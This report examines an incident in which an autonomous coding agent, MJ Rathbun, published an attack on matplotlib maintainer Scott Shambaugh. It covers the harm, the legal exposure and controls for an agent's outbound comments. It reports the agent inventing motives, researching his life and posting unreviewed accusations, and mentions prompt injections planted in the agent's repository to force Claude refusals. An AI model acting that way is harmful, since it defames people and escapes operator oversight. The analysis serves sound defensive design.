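None of the published evidence points to planted instructions in the matplotlib case. Shambaugh's closing comment was visible to everyone and contained no such instructions, and he doesn't list outside manipulation among his three explanations. If the agent did pick up something harmful, Moltbook is the most likely place, but nobody has published what it read there. People did try to manipulate the agent later. A commenter on Shambaugh's third post reported that, after the story spread, many people filled the agent's repository and blog with prompt injections and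 text meant to make Claude models refuse to continue.

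## Harm to the people named, and who is answerable

The attack on Shambaugh took up a good deal of his time, and within days a news site had published invented quotations attributed to him. The attack didn't get the agent's code merged, and nobody has reported that he lost any work because of it. GitHub's rules make the agent's operator responsible, and the law probably does too, but no court seems to have ruled on a post that an agent published without anyone reading it first.

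### What the attack cost him

Shambaugh called the attack "ineffectual" in his first account but wrote in his second that it had been effective. He seems to have been judging its effect on two different groups. The post didn't persuade matplotlib's maintainers, but about a quarter of the commenters he saw took the agent's side. Nobody knows whether any of those commenters treated him differently afterwards.

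The lost time, all of it volunteered, is easier to establish. Shambaugh spent hours drafting his first account because he wanted his own version in circulation early, and he later wrote three more. The other maintainers had to deal with a thread of more than 180 comments before they locked it.

He was also unusually well prepared. He had tried Claude Code, had followed the release of OpenClaw and knew that his attacker was an agent, so he didn't have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might come after him. He had already removed his details from data brokers and frozen his credit reports. He reasonably predicts that the next thousand targets will be less ready. Demir, the student who correctly warned about malware in AISI's test, thought he was arguing with people and began to doubt his warning.

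Demir's moment of doubt is also the best evidence that an agent's comments can put pressure on someone's judgment. Matplotlib's maintainers kept the request closed, but a maintainer who works alone might merge a questionable change because arguing would take longer than reviewing it. The harm would be hard to detect because nobody would record that as the reason for the merge.

No published account describes a maintainer leaving a project because an agent attacked them. AI-written submissions can make a project withdraw something it used to offer, as when Stenberg closed curl's bug bounty, but he did so because of the volume of poor reports, not personal attacks.

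Some people thought the alarm was excessive. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* quotes the agent's promise to keep its responses "focused on the work, not the people" and describes an earlier post on the agent's blog that was just a template, with bracketed gaps for the topic and main point. One post followed quickly by an apology is fairly mild harassment, but the apology didn't correct any of the claims, and Shambaugh had to do that himself.

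### The withdrawn Ars Technica article

On Friday 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack with quotes attributed to Shambaugh's blog. He had never written them. One warned that an agent's false claims could become "part of a persistent public record". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported another, about communities that need "tools and norms" to cope with autonomous systems. Both sound like things Shambaugh might say, which may be why nobody caught them.

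Shambaugh said Ars hadn't contacted him. His blog blocks AI tools from copying its pages, and he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the post and made up plausible quotations instead.

Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, who co-wrote the article, took full responsibility. According to his explanation, reported in Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, he was working in bed with a fever and tried to extract exact quotations from the blog with an experimental tool based on Claude Code. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT to help him understand why, and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's words. He said that he and his co-author had written the article themselves, and that the co-author had no part in the error.

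404 Media says Ars removed the article later that Friday. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* puts the removal two days later, but a message from an Ars staff member, which a reader copied into the comments on Shambaugh's blog, says the article was down by Friday afternoon. In an editor's note on Sunday, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher called the fabricated quotations "a serious failure of our standards" and said the site had apologized to Shambaugh. By 28 February, Edwards' staff page described him in the past tense, and Dupré reports that Ars had dismissed him.

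According to Shambaugh, when Ars removed the whole article, some readers concluded that the story of the attack was false. He asked the site to restore the text and say exactly what had been wrong with it.

Even so, Shambaugh described the episode as an example of accountability working. More than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement, and they knew whom to blame. The editor and the reporter both answered them, whereas at that point nobody had admitted to running MJ Rathbun.

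### Other false versions, and what the chatbots did

The site of Atoms, a software vendor, published a much stranger version, *When Algorithms Go Rogue* (2026), on 14 February. In it, the victim is called Shamir, and the attacker is his personal assistant, an agent named Sham that has access to his email and calendar and publishes the attack on his own blog. Almost none of this is true. The page listed no references. Its counter showed no reads, so it probably misled few people, but a search engine or chatbot could still pick it up.

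Techdirt's *Ars Fires Reporter For Accidentally Using Fake AI Quotes* was wrong about the operator's role, or at least went beyond the evidence, when it stated as fact that a coder "had his AI agent create an entire smear campaign". The operator denies ordering the post, and nobody has proved otherwise. If the operator's name were public, this claim could damage their reputation too.

Shambaugh worried most about how other AI systems would interpret the attack. He imagined an employer asking ChatGPT to review his job application and being told that he was a prejudiced hypocrite. When he asked several chatbots to research the situation, their safety filters often ended the conversation immediately. He gave the AI companies credit for this.

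Two readers suggested instead that Claude stopped because it opened pages in the agent's repository where people had planted text to make it refuse. That wouldn't explain a refusal by another company's chatbot, and nobody seems to have tested either explanation. Shambaugh doesn't report a chatbot repeating the accusations. A refusal could still do some harm, since an employer who asks about a candidate and gets a safety warning might think badly of them.

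### Operator, model provider, software maker and platform

GitHub's current terms of service took effect on 27 April 2026, about ten weeks after the attack. They state that "You must be a human to create an Account", but they allow a person to set up a machine account used only for automated tasks. Several people may direct such an account, but its owner "is ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". Users are also responsible for the content they post "and any harm resulting from it". Under these terms, an operator's claim that the agent acted alone is therefore not an excuse.

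These terms are a contract between GitHub and the operator. Shambaugh could ask GitHub to enforce them, but he probably couldn't sue the operator for breaking them. They also don't help much in identifying the operator, since a free account requires a valid email address but not a real name.

In a comment that Shambaugh reproduces, the agent disputed that its operator was responsible. It argued that a boss can discipline or dismiss an employee, whereas an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. This is wrong, because an operator can cancel the agent's access token, require approval for each post or turn the agent off. This operator had told the agent to answer comments without asking. They also kept it running for six days after the attack, which is harder to excuse because the agent had told them about the angry reaction.

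A model's provider has some responsibility for how readily the model writes character attacks. Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude refuse such requests on their own websites. But a provider may not know that a draft is about to go on a public page, and it can't take the page down. In this case, no outsider knows which provider to ask.

OpenClaw's developers write the default files, including the rule about asking first, which Rathbun's file lacked. They can improve the defaults, but they can't switch off an agent running on somebody else's computer.

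GitHub can remove content that breaks its rules and suspend an account at any time, without notice. Its terms exclude liability for damages arising from "statements or conduct of any third party on the Service", and users agree to cover GitHub's costs if their use of the service leads to a claim. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects a platform from being treated as the publisher of someone else's content. European law generally protects a host unless it learns that particular content is illegal and fails to act.

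Deleting the agent's GitHub account would remove its website files but leave its accusation in matplotlib's thread until a maintainer removed it. When a user closes an account, GitHub deletes the content of its repositories within 90 days, but keeps what the user contributed to other people's repositories and whatever other users have copied. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account, because he wanted a public record.

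### Whether the post was defamatory

In American law, a plaintiff suing for defamation generally must show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them to somebody else. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant was at fault and, in many cases, that the statement did harm. Opinions are usually safe if they can't be proved true or false, or if they rest on accurate facts given to the reader. Writing "I think" in front of a factual accusation doesn't turn it into an opinion, as the Supreme Court explained in Milkovich v. Lorain Journal in 1990.

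| What the agent wrote about Shambaugh | Fact or opinion | Prospects in an American court |
|---|---|---|
| He was insecure and protecting a "little fiefdom" | A guess about motive | Poor, because nobody can prove a motive like this false |
| He was a hypocrite | A conclusion from his record | Slightly better, because the agent omitted that he had measured the 36% speed-up himself |
| He asked himself "what's my value?" | An invented thought in quotation marks, introduced as what the agent thinks happened | Uncertain, because invented quotations can be defamatory but readers could see this one was a guess |
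| He decided that AI agents aren't welcome | A factual claim that distorts the project's policy | Weak, because many people would think no worse of him for it |

A defamation suit over most of the post would probably fail even if a person had written it. The most hurtful passages are about Shambaugh's motives, and they are also the hardest to prove false. If an agent wrote "Dana put a backdoor in the last release", the legal risk would be much greater, because a court could check whether that was true.

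Fault is harder to judge when nobody read the text before it was posted. A private person normally has to show at least negligence, meaning a reasonable publisher would have taken more care. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. Shambaugh was probably a private person when the post appeared, and the operator couldn't use the fame the attack brought him to argue otherwise.

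Software has no beliefs for a court to examine. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts may instead look at the company's conduct, such as whether it was reckless in deploying a model or failed to correct a false statement after notice. The same approach would suit an agent's operator. An operator who told an agent to blog frequently and to reply without asking first, and who left its accusations online after complaints, could be negligent.

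Actual malice would be much harder to prove against an operator who never read the post, since they had no opinion about whether it was true. This could reward operators for not reading what their agents post. A court might prevent that by treating deliberate ignorance as recklessness, as American courts have sometimes done with human publishers, but it would need evidence that the operator avoided the truth on purpose.

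Publication of the post is easier to show, because anyone could open the page. In the radio host Mark Walters's case, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT's answers weren't published. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024) reports that the company described its product as "a private drafting tool" whose users are responsible for what it writes. That argument wouldn't help Rathbun's operator, who told the agent to build a public website. If anything, it suggests that the operator is responsible, as the user. No court seems to have decided whether someone publishes a statement by setting up the agent that posts it.

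### What courts have decided about AI-generated statements

Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a user that he had embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation. Judge Tracie Cason in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* gives two of her reasons. She found that a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, because OpenAI warned users that answers might be wrong. She also found that OpenAI hadn't been negligent, and its expert had testified that the company led the industry in trying to reduce such errors.

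A court in Munich took the opposite view of warnings. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that people know not to trust AI blindly and could have checked the linked sources. According to an account of the ruling reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026), the court rejected this argument and called the summaries "the defendant's own statements". The linked pages didn't make the accusations, so the publishers had nobody else to sue. Financial Express' *Google held liable for AI Mode's incorrect* reports that the court called this a possible "protection gap".

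The Munich decision of 28 May 2026 is a temporary injunction. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* reports that Google faces fines of up to $285,000 if it repeats the statements, and that it plans to appeal.

In Delaware, the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google, alleging that its AI products accused him of sexual assault and invented a criminal record for him. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case, but Starbuck hasn't yet had to prove his claims. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) explains that at this stage in Delaware, a plaintiff's version of events only has to be conceivable.

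Part of Starbuck's evidence is the chatbot's own output, which allegedly said that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was calling its AI unreliable while relying on its output, but the judge wouldn't assume at this stage that the output was never true. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's "sensational" theory for proving actual malice, which uses the chatbot's statements as evidence against its maker. The MJ Rathbun case shows why such evidence is risky, since the agent claimed both that it had deployed itself and that its operator had deployed it.

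Another suit over false statements by Google's AI, brought by the company LTL LED, is at an earlier stage. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* notes that a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026.

These cases concern companies whose own products gave false answers. None concerns an operator whose agent posted on a public site, or the provider of a model that someone else used to run such an agent. MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an AI agent, and an operator might argue that this was a warning like ChatGPT's. But readers of a blog haven't agreed to any terms, and telling them that an author is an AI doesn't tell them that its accusations may be false.

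Section 230 probably wouldn't protect the operator either. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that the law covers only information that comes from somebody else, and that an AI company is at least partly responsible for creating what its product writes. The same reasoning should apply to an operator whose agent invents an accusation, but no court seems to have tested it.

Shambaugh would first have to find out whom to sue. American courts can let a plaintiff sue an unnamed person and order a platform to hand over account records, usually after the plaintiff shows that the claim has some merit. Shambaugh has found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

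### European data protection law

A person in Europe might have a better claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because it covers true information and opinions as well as false statements of fact. There is no published evidence that Shambaugh or the operator is in Europe. Suppose instead that Dana, the invented maintainer of the date library, lives in Lyon, and an operator in Berlin runs an agent that publishes a similar post about her.

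The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A commit with Dana's name and email address qualifies, and so does the commit's timestamp, because it shows when she was working. A username counts if someone could reasonably work out who is behind it. The data is still protected even though Dana made it public. The agent's opinion of her is probably personal data too, since the European Court of Justice held in Nowak (2017) that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data.

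The regulation exempts purely personal or household activity, but the same court decided in Lindqvist (2003) that the exemption didn't cover a woman who had described her fellow parish volunteers on a public web page. The operator in Berlin would therefore probably be the "controller", the person who decides why and how to use the data and has to obey the rules. They might argue that the agent made those decisions. No court seems to have considered that argument, but it looks weak, because the operator chose to run the agent and gave it a website.

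A controller needs a legal basis for using personal data. Dana hasn't consented to the profile, so the likeliest basis is "legitimate interests", which has three parts:

1. The operator has a genuine and lawful reason for using the data.
2. The use is necessary for that reason.
3. Dana's interests and rights don't outweigh it.

Looking up who last changed a line, so that the right person can review a fix, should pass the test easily, because contributors expect it and it uses very little information. A page that combines Dana's rejected pull requests with her employer and her hobbies would be much less likely to pass the second and third parts. The operator could complain about a closed pull request without most of that material, and Dana wouldn't expect anyone to use her commits this way.

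The operator would normally also have to tell Dana what data they had collected about her and why, usually within a month, though there are exceptions, including one for disproportionate effort. An operator who doesn't know what the agent is collecting can't give her this information.

Dana could ask the operator to correct inaccurate data. This would be straightforward if the agent had credited her with someone else's commit. It's less clear how anyone could correct "Dana is insecure", but she might ask the operator to delete it or to show her own statement beside it. She could also object to the whole page and ask the operator to erase it, and she could complain to a data protection authority without paying for a lawsuit.

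Erasure is much harder for the commits themselves. Git calculates each commit's ID from its contents, including the author's name and email address and the ID of the commit before it. Changing Dana's address in an old commit therefore changes the ID of every commit built on it, and existing copies of the repository no longer match. A project can use a `.mailmap` file to display a different name or address, but the original stays in the history. Projects might refuse an erasure request because they need the record to show who wrote and licensed the code, but the extent to which that justifies a refusal is unsettled.

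The operator's best defence would be freedom of expression, which can sometimes override the right to erasure under the GDPR. European countries also have exemptions for journalism, and the European Court of Justice has ruled that journalism can include a private individual's online video. Nobody seems to have asked a court whether journalism can also include a post that no human wrote or read.

### Criticizing a maintainer by name

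Maintainers have power, and people should be free to criticize how they use it. Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month, and someone whose change Shambaugh rejects should be able to say so publicly. Leaving out his name wouldn't always be fairer, because readers might suspect every maintainer on the project. A rule against naming people would also protect the few maintainers who treat newcomers badly.

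The law mostly accepts this argument, which is one reason a defamation suit over the post would be hard to win. Much of what the agent wrote would be legitimate, if unpleasant, from a contributor who believed it, but it's doubtful that anybody did. The operator says they hadn't read the post, and the agent apologized within a day or so without withdrawing any of its claims, which suggests it didn't have much conviction either.

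The Munich court gave Google's summaries less free-speech protection for a similar reason, calling them "the result of an algorithm" rather than an expression of personal conviction. That reasoning shouldn't extend to everything written with AI. Someone who reads an agent's draft, agrees with it and posts it has expressed their own view, and Shambaugh could ask them to defend it.

The agent also made up Shambaugh's thoughts and brought up his hobbies, neither of which helps anyone judge whether he was right to close the request. An agent can do all this in about half an hour and then start on somebody else, whereas a human critic has to give up an evening to research a stranger and may lose friends if the accusations turn out to be false.

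The agent could still have criticized the decision. It could have written that Shambaugh closed its pull request because matplotlib requires a human contributor, linked to the thread and argued that the policy was a mistake.

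## Checking a comment before the agent posts it

An operator can check an agent's draft before it's posted, allowing an argument about a closed pull request but blocking a theory about the maintainer's insecurity. The check can filter comments based on their text, or it can limit what the agent can publish regardless of the text. Limits are cruder but safer for now, because nobody seems to have tested a text filter on polite comments that attribute made-up motives to people.

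### Five steps of an outbound filter

An outbound filter checks text that an agent is about to publish, and can allow, change, hold or block it. No published filter seems to do this for statements about people in issue threads, but one could work like this:

1. Find the people. The filter looks for usernames, names and email addresses, for phrases such as "the reviewer" or "whoever closed this", and for links to a person's commits.
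2. Link each claim to its target. In "@dana, the date parser is broken", the claim is about the parser, and Dana is only the person addressed.
3. Classify each claim as a mention, an attribution, a judgment of the work or a characterization. "This function is hard to follow" judges the work, while "Dana can't write clear code" characterizes Dana.
4. Check attributions against the record. If the draft has Dana closing a pull request, the filter looks up which account closed it.
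5. Allow the comment, rewrite it, hold it for a person to read, or block it.

The fourth step checks claims that someone broke something, along with attributions, but plain git blame isn't enough evidence for these claims. The filter should require a test that passes before the commit and fails after it.

Suppose Dana has closed an agent's pull request, number 212, with a note that the team will replace the date parser next month. The agent might draft any of these three invented comments. The first asks for a review:

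> @dana, I've opened a smaller fix for the 29 February crash. The new test passes just before commit `4e1b7c2` and fails after it. Could you take a look?

Another blames her:

> Dana closed #212 without giving a reason. The leap-year check still crashes on 29 February, and the code around it is hard to follow. Dana broke it in March.

The last is friendly:

> Thank you for your time, and no hard feelings at all! It's only natural for a maintainer to feel protective of code she has looked after for so long.

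| Step | Request for review | Blame | Friendly guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found | @dana, and the author of the linked commit | Dana, twice | "A maintainer", who must be Dana |
| Target of the claims | The commit | Dana and the code | Dana |
| Kind of claim | Mention and attribution | Attribution, blame and a judgment of the work | Characterization |
| Record | The test gives the result described | Dana did give a reason, and Tom made the March commit | Nothing to check |
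| Result | Allow | Rewrite | Hold |

In the comment that blames Dana, the filter can delete the sentences about her and keep the one about the code, which is safer than rephrasing them. *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews* (Anindya, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to turn toxic review comments into civil ones. It got the tone right 95% of the time but scored only 67% for preserving the content, so rephrasing a bug report could garble the technical details. Rephrasing can also leave the accusation in place. For example, "this is ego and insecurity" could become "this may come from a place of uncertainty", which is just as made up and harder to object to.

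The filter could also delete the friendly guess and let the thanks through. Holding the comment is better, because the operator then learns that the agent has started writing about a maintainer's feelings. If nobody is available to read held comments, the filter should block the comment.

An operator who lets every kind remark through will also let through friendly guesses about people's motives. Most people would want an agent to be able to write "Dana has been very patient," even though it characterizes her. "Dana is understandably protective" is just as warm, but it gives her a motive she never expressed. A simple rule would be to allow thanks for what a person did and hold anything about why they did it.

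If the filter returns a blocked draft to the agent with an explanation, the agent may reword the accusation until it passes. The operator should allow the agent only one retry and, if that draft is also blocked, either send it to a person or delete it.

### How well the parts work

Tools for finding personal data in repositories exist. *Deploying Privacy Guardrails for LLMs* (2025) describes one that screens pull requests for names, email addresses, phone numbers and dates. It scores them by context, so "John Doe" next to an email address counts as highly sensitive, and it stops the merge until someone reviews the pull request. *CIDR* (2026), which presents a dataset of companies' source code, uses a tool that replaces people's names in commit records, code comments and commit messages. Nobody seems to have published accuracy figures for such detectors on text that developers write.

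Searching by pattern is likely to produce false positives. *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* (2024) describes applying 761 search patterns for passwords and keys to issue reports, where harmless commit hashes and build IDs look much like secrets. Names are also ambiguous. Jenkins, for example, is both a surname and a popular build server. A comment filter can narrow the search by using the thread the comment is for. It can list everyone who has posted there or appears in the project's history and search for those names. If the comment mentions "whoever closed this", the filter can identify the person from the closing event.

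Most research on the later steps is about toxicity. In *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue*, Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield (2026) built a system that detects offensive comments on developer sites and then classifies the target as an individual, a group, a technology or the writer. The best models scored between 0.56 and 0.94 on F1, which combines precision and recall, with an average of 0.85 across the system's tasks. But the system looks for a target only after it has classified a comment as offensive, so it would probably drop the friendly guess about Dana at the first stage, without identifying whom the guess was about.

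In the same research, Cheriyan and colleagues labelled thousands of comments that Stack Overflow had deleted. About 89% of the milder ones targeted an individual, compared with 53% of the explicitly offensive ones. A filter that mainly checks for swearing would therefore mostly catch the comments less likely to be about one person.

Two toxicity detectors built for developers' comments have published scores. *The Landscape of Toxicity* (2025) applied one, ToxiCR, to 101.5 million pull request comments. Anindya and colleagues built the other, ToxiShield, as a browser extension that flags a comment, explains the problem and suggests a civil version. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* later tested ToxiShield's detector and a large general-purpose model on other material.

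| Detector | Test material | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiCR | 600 of the pull request comments it flagged | Precision 0.89 | *The Landscape of Toxicity* |
| ToxiCR | Relabelled text from locked issues | Recall 0.87 | *The Landscape of Toxicity* |
| ToxiShield | Review comments from its own dataset, about a quarter of them toxic | Precision 0.98, recall 0.96, F1 0.97 | Anindya and colleagues |
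| ToxiShield, retrained | 5,000 GitHub conversations that people had checked | F1 0.148 | *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* |
| Nemotron-3-Super, a general model | 898 conversations, 202 of them toxic | Recall 0.50, no false alarms | *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,200 comments, sorted into 11 types of toxicity | Average F1 0.42 | Anindya and colleagues |

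ToxiShield's fall from 0.97 to 0.148 is the most useful result in the table for anyone thinking of installing a filter. Calculations from the published scores suggest that it caught about 68 of the 197 toxic conversations in the set of 5,000 and raised roughly 650 false alarms. It often flagged momentary frustration without accounting for the surrounding discussion. The comparison is a little unfair, because ToxiShield was trained on single comments and tested here on conversations. But an operator's agent will also write things that don't resemble the training data.

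Technical language causes some of the false alarms. *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions* (2020) warned that general detectors may flag "kill", "junk" and "dump", which are common words in programming. Anindya and colleagues' rewriting stage treated a comment as toxic because it suggested a variable name containing the word "disgusting".

The toxic comments that detectors miss matter more here. ToxiShield's detector failed on passive aggression and mockery. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized profanity but had trouble with vaguer types of toxicity. Newer models may do better, but Nemotron-3-Super, a large model, still missed half the toxic conversations. None of these tests measured whether a detector can detect an invented motive.

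*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* tested three ways to choose which of a model's labels a person should check. A small model labelled the 898 conversations and rated its own confidence. Sending its least confident answers to a person caught only 14% of its mistakes, and sending the conversations on which a second model disagreed caught 5%. In the third method, the model also scored each conversation on eight qualities, such as escalation and subtle criticism, and a simple program learned to recognize the combinations that led to errors. This caught 69% of the mistakes while sending 9% of the conversations to a person. An operator could copy this design, but would first need several hundred hand-labelled comments about people.

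### Why most alarms would be false

Rude comments are rare in code review. ToxiCR flagged 0.74% of the pull request comments it checked, and *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) reports that 1.23% of the comments in a code-review dataset were uncivil. Nobody knows how often agents characterize people, but the rate is probably even lower, and it is hard for any filter to catch such rare comments without raising many false alarms.

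Take some invented figures. An agent writes 10,000 comments, of which 10 characterize a person. The filter has 90% recall, so it catches 9 of the 10. It also raises a false alarm on 2% of the other 9,990 comments, which is about 200. The share of its flags that are right is

9 ÷ (9 + 200) ≈ 4%

A filter that sounds accurate would therefore be wrong 24 times out of 25 when it flagged something.

Now suppose that only 2,000 of the 10,000 comments refer to anyone, and that all 10 characterizations are among them. If the filter screens only those 2,000, it still catches 9, but the false alarms fall to about 40:

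9 ÷ (9 + 40) ≈ 18%

First picking out the comments that mention people makes the flags about four times as likely to be right, with the same classifier. This only works if the search for people is good. A search for usernames alone would miss the friendly guess about Dana, which doesn't name her. The false-alarm rate might also be higher among comments that mention people, because they are harder to judge.

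The share of correct flags depends heavily on the 2% false-alarm rate. ToxiCR's results on pull request comments imply a rate below 0.1%, and at that rate about half the flags on the full 10,000 comments would be correct. But ToxiCR is designed to detect open hostility, which is easier to distinguish from ordinary review than a guess about someone's motives is.

Reviewing flagged comments needn't take long. For *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, two researchers reviewed 1,874 flagged conversations in about 16 hours, or about half a minute each. At that rate, 209 flags would take about 1 hour 45 minutes and 49 would take 25 minutes. Checking whether an attribution is true would take longer than judging its tone.

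### Limits that don't depend on the wording

A filter can't stop a comment that the agent posts by another route. *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that warns people about passwords and keys in an issue before they submit it. The tool works inside GitHub's web page, and ToxiShield also runs in the browser. Rathbun posted its comments through GitHub's command-line tool, so neither would have checked them. The filter therefore has to hold the access token, and the agent must not have a copy.

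Readers of Shambaugh's blog made a similar point, though some were promoting their own software. Nenad N wrote that Rathbun's entire safety layer was in its persona file. Curtis wrote that with such a set-up, "you don't have a firewall; you have a suggestion box." His tool makes an agent ask permission before each important action, and he thought it would have kept the attack in a queue of drafts.

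GitHub Agentic Workflows separates writing a comment from posting it. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the agent has no write permission and can only request an action, such as adding a comment to an issue. A separate job with its own permissions checks the request against the operator's settings and carries it out. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) says the designers wanted agents to have "zero access to secrets", which include access tokens. Unless the operator adds a review, the second job posts any comment the settings permit, even if no one has read it.

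| Setting | Default | Stricter choice | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged mode | Off | Show comments as previews and post nothing | Somebody has to read the previews |
| Comments per run | One | Run the agent less often | One comment can do the harm |
| Mentions | Collaborators and people involved in the thread can get a notification | Disable every mention | The name is still readable |
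| Links | Only to GitHub's domains, unless the operator adds others | Add no others | Accusations in the comment itself |
| Required reviewers | None | Hold the posting job until a person approves it | A reviewer who approves without reading |

Staged mode is the simplest way to make an agent draft its output without posting it. The operator can turn it on for comments alone, so the agent still opens pull requests but its comments appear only in a summary of the run. The agent also writes the description of each pull request, so the operator should check that too.

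The comment cap applies to each run, so an agent that runs every hour could post 59 comments in 59 hours without breaking it. An operator who wants to limit the total needs a daily count across all runs. Caps are better at preventing large volumes of messages, such as the AI Village agents' unsolicited emails to programmers, than at preventing a single nasty remark.

GitHub's default for mentions protects strangers better than it protects the maintainer who has just rejected a change. If the agent tags someone unconnected with the project, the posting job puts the username in backticks to prevent a notification. Dana is a collaborator, so tagging her does notify her. With `mentions: false`, the job puts backticks around every username, but she will still get a notification if she follows the thread, and everyone can still read her name.

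Required reviewers come closest to a full approval gate, which holds an action until a person approves it. Operators can also add a wait timer, but the delay helps only if someone looks at the comment before it is posted. The gate covers the whole posting job, so it holds routine comments as well as those about people. GitHub lets operators gate only comments about people, but they would have to write a custom job to sort the comments.

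OpenClaw's approvals instead control the commands an agent runs on the host computer. *Exec approvals* describes modes that range from blocking every command to running everything without asking. In between, the operator can list permitted commands and have the agent ask about the rest. The list can also restrict a command's arguments, so a rule could let an agent run `gh pr view`, which displays a pull request, but not `gh pr comment`.

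The approver sees the command the agent wants to run. If the agent has saved its comment in a file, the approval prompt may show only the file's name. A `git push` that publishes a web page looks the same whether the page is about array shapes or Scott Shambaugh. An operator who wants to approve the text itself needs a separate step that displays it.

An agent should need separate permission to use a new publishing channel, whatever it plans to write there. If it has only ever posted in issue threads, it should have to ask before it creates a website, joins a social network or emails a stranger. These requests are rare, so reviewing them takes the operator almost no time, and each new channel greatly increases the number of people the agent can reach.

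### Approval fatigue and switched-off checks

People who have to approve many harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Nobody seems to have measured this among people who supervise coding agents' comments, but Rathbun's operator answered the agent's reports of new comments with "you respond, dont ask me". If required to approve drafts, the operator would probably have approved them all unread or removed the requirement.

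The number of requests depends heavily on what triggers them. Suppose an agent posts 20 comments a week, with the same invented rates as before.

| What needs approval | Requests a year | Characterizations among them |
|---|---|---|
| Every comment | 1,040 | 1 |
| Comments that refer to a person | 208 | 1 |
| Comments the filter flags | About 22 | About 1 |
| Comments that refer to a person and that the filter flags | About 5 | About 1 |

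A person can read five requests a year carefully. But if the agent asks for approval only when the classifier flags a comment, the classifier could miss the one that needed review, and the evidence on passive aggression suggests that it might. Approving every comment that refers to a person means about four requests a week and doesn't depend on a classifier detecting tone. For an agent that talks to strangers, reading four short comments a week is a reasonable amount of work. An operator with a hundred agents would have 400 to read each week and would probably need the classifier to filter them.

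When an operator chooses "Always allow" for a command, OpenClaw saves approval for exactly that command in that folder. Because `git push` in a blog's folder is the same command for every post, one click could cover everything the agent ever publishes there. Some agents can also get lasting permission to use a particular tool with any arguments, such as `publish_page`, the example in OpenClaw's documentation.

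The records of approval also lack detail. OpenClaw lets a person add a reason when deciding on a request from the command line, but doesn't save the reason with the approval. An operator who later wants to know why they let a comment through has to rely on memory.

OpenClaw runs commands on an ordinary host without asking by default, so many operators never have to turn approvals off. A May 2026 version of its documentation, *exec approvals*, says that "YOLO is the default host behavior unless you tighten it explicitly". YOLO, short for "you only live once", is OpenClaw's name for running with no approvals. A preset of the same name restores that behavior in one command, while the "cautious" preset limits the agent to listed commands and asks about others. Agents in OpenClaw's own sandbox start with such commands blocked.

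The permissive default is reasonable for reading files and running tests, which a coding agent does constantly. It may run hundreds of commands to fix one bug, and few people would keep using a tool that asked about each of them. This reasoning hardly applies to publishing, because few of those commands post anything. An operator could require approval for those few and leave reading and testing unrestricted.

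If nobody answers a prompt before it times out, OpenClaw denies the command by default, which suits an agent that works through the night. An operator can change this so that unanswered commands are approved, but then the agent could post unreviewed comments about people while the operator is asleep.

### What would have stopped the matplotlib post

After Shambaugh closed Rathbun's pull request, the agent researched him, published the post on its own site and linked to it from the thread. It then reposted the comment to fix a wrong link. Nobody has published the agent's approval settings, so the table is based on the assumption that the operator had set up each control and left it on.

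| Control | Step it would have stopped | What could still have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Draft-only permission for comments and web pages | Publishing the post and commenting in the thread | Research on Shambaugh, and a draft about him |
| Approval for any text about a person | The same steps, if the operator read the drafts | Publication, if the operator approved without reading |
| Approval for new publishing channels | None, because the operator had asked for the blog | The whole sequence |
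| Filter on comments only | Probably the comment accusing him of "gatekeeping behavior" | The post on the agent's site |
| Filter on comments and web pages | Probably both, since the post called him insecure | Politer guesses about his motives |
| One comment per run | Reposting the comment in the same run | The post, and an accusation with a broken link |
| Disabled mentions | The notification from his username | The post, the comment and his name in both |
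| Restricted links | Perhaps the link to the post | The post, and the accusation in the comment |

The link rule always allows GitHub's own domains, so an operator would have to test whether it also allows websites that GitHub hosts for its users. Filters and approvals have to cover the agent's website as well as the thread, or most of the attack gets through. None of these controls would have stopped the agent from looking up Shambaugh's public record. A strict list of permitted commands could have, but it would also have blocked useful searches, such as finding out who knows a piece of code.

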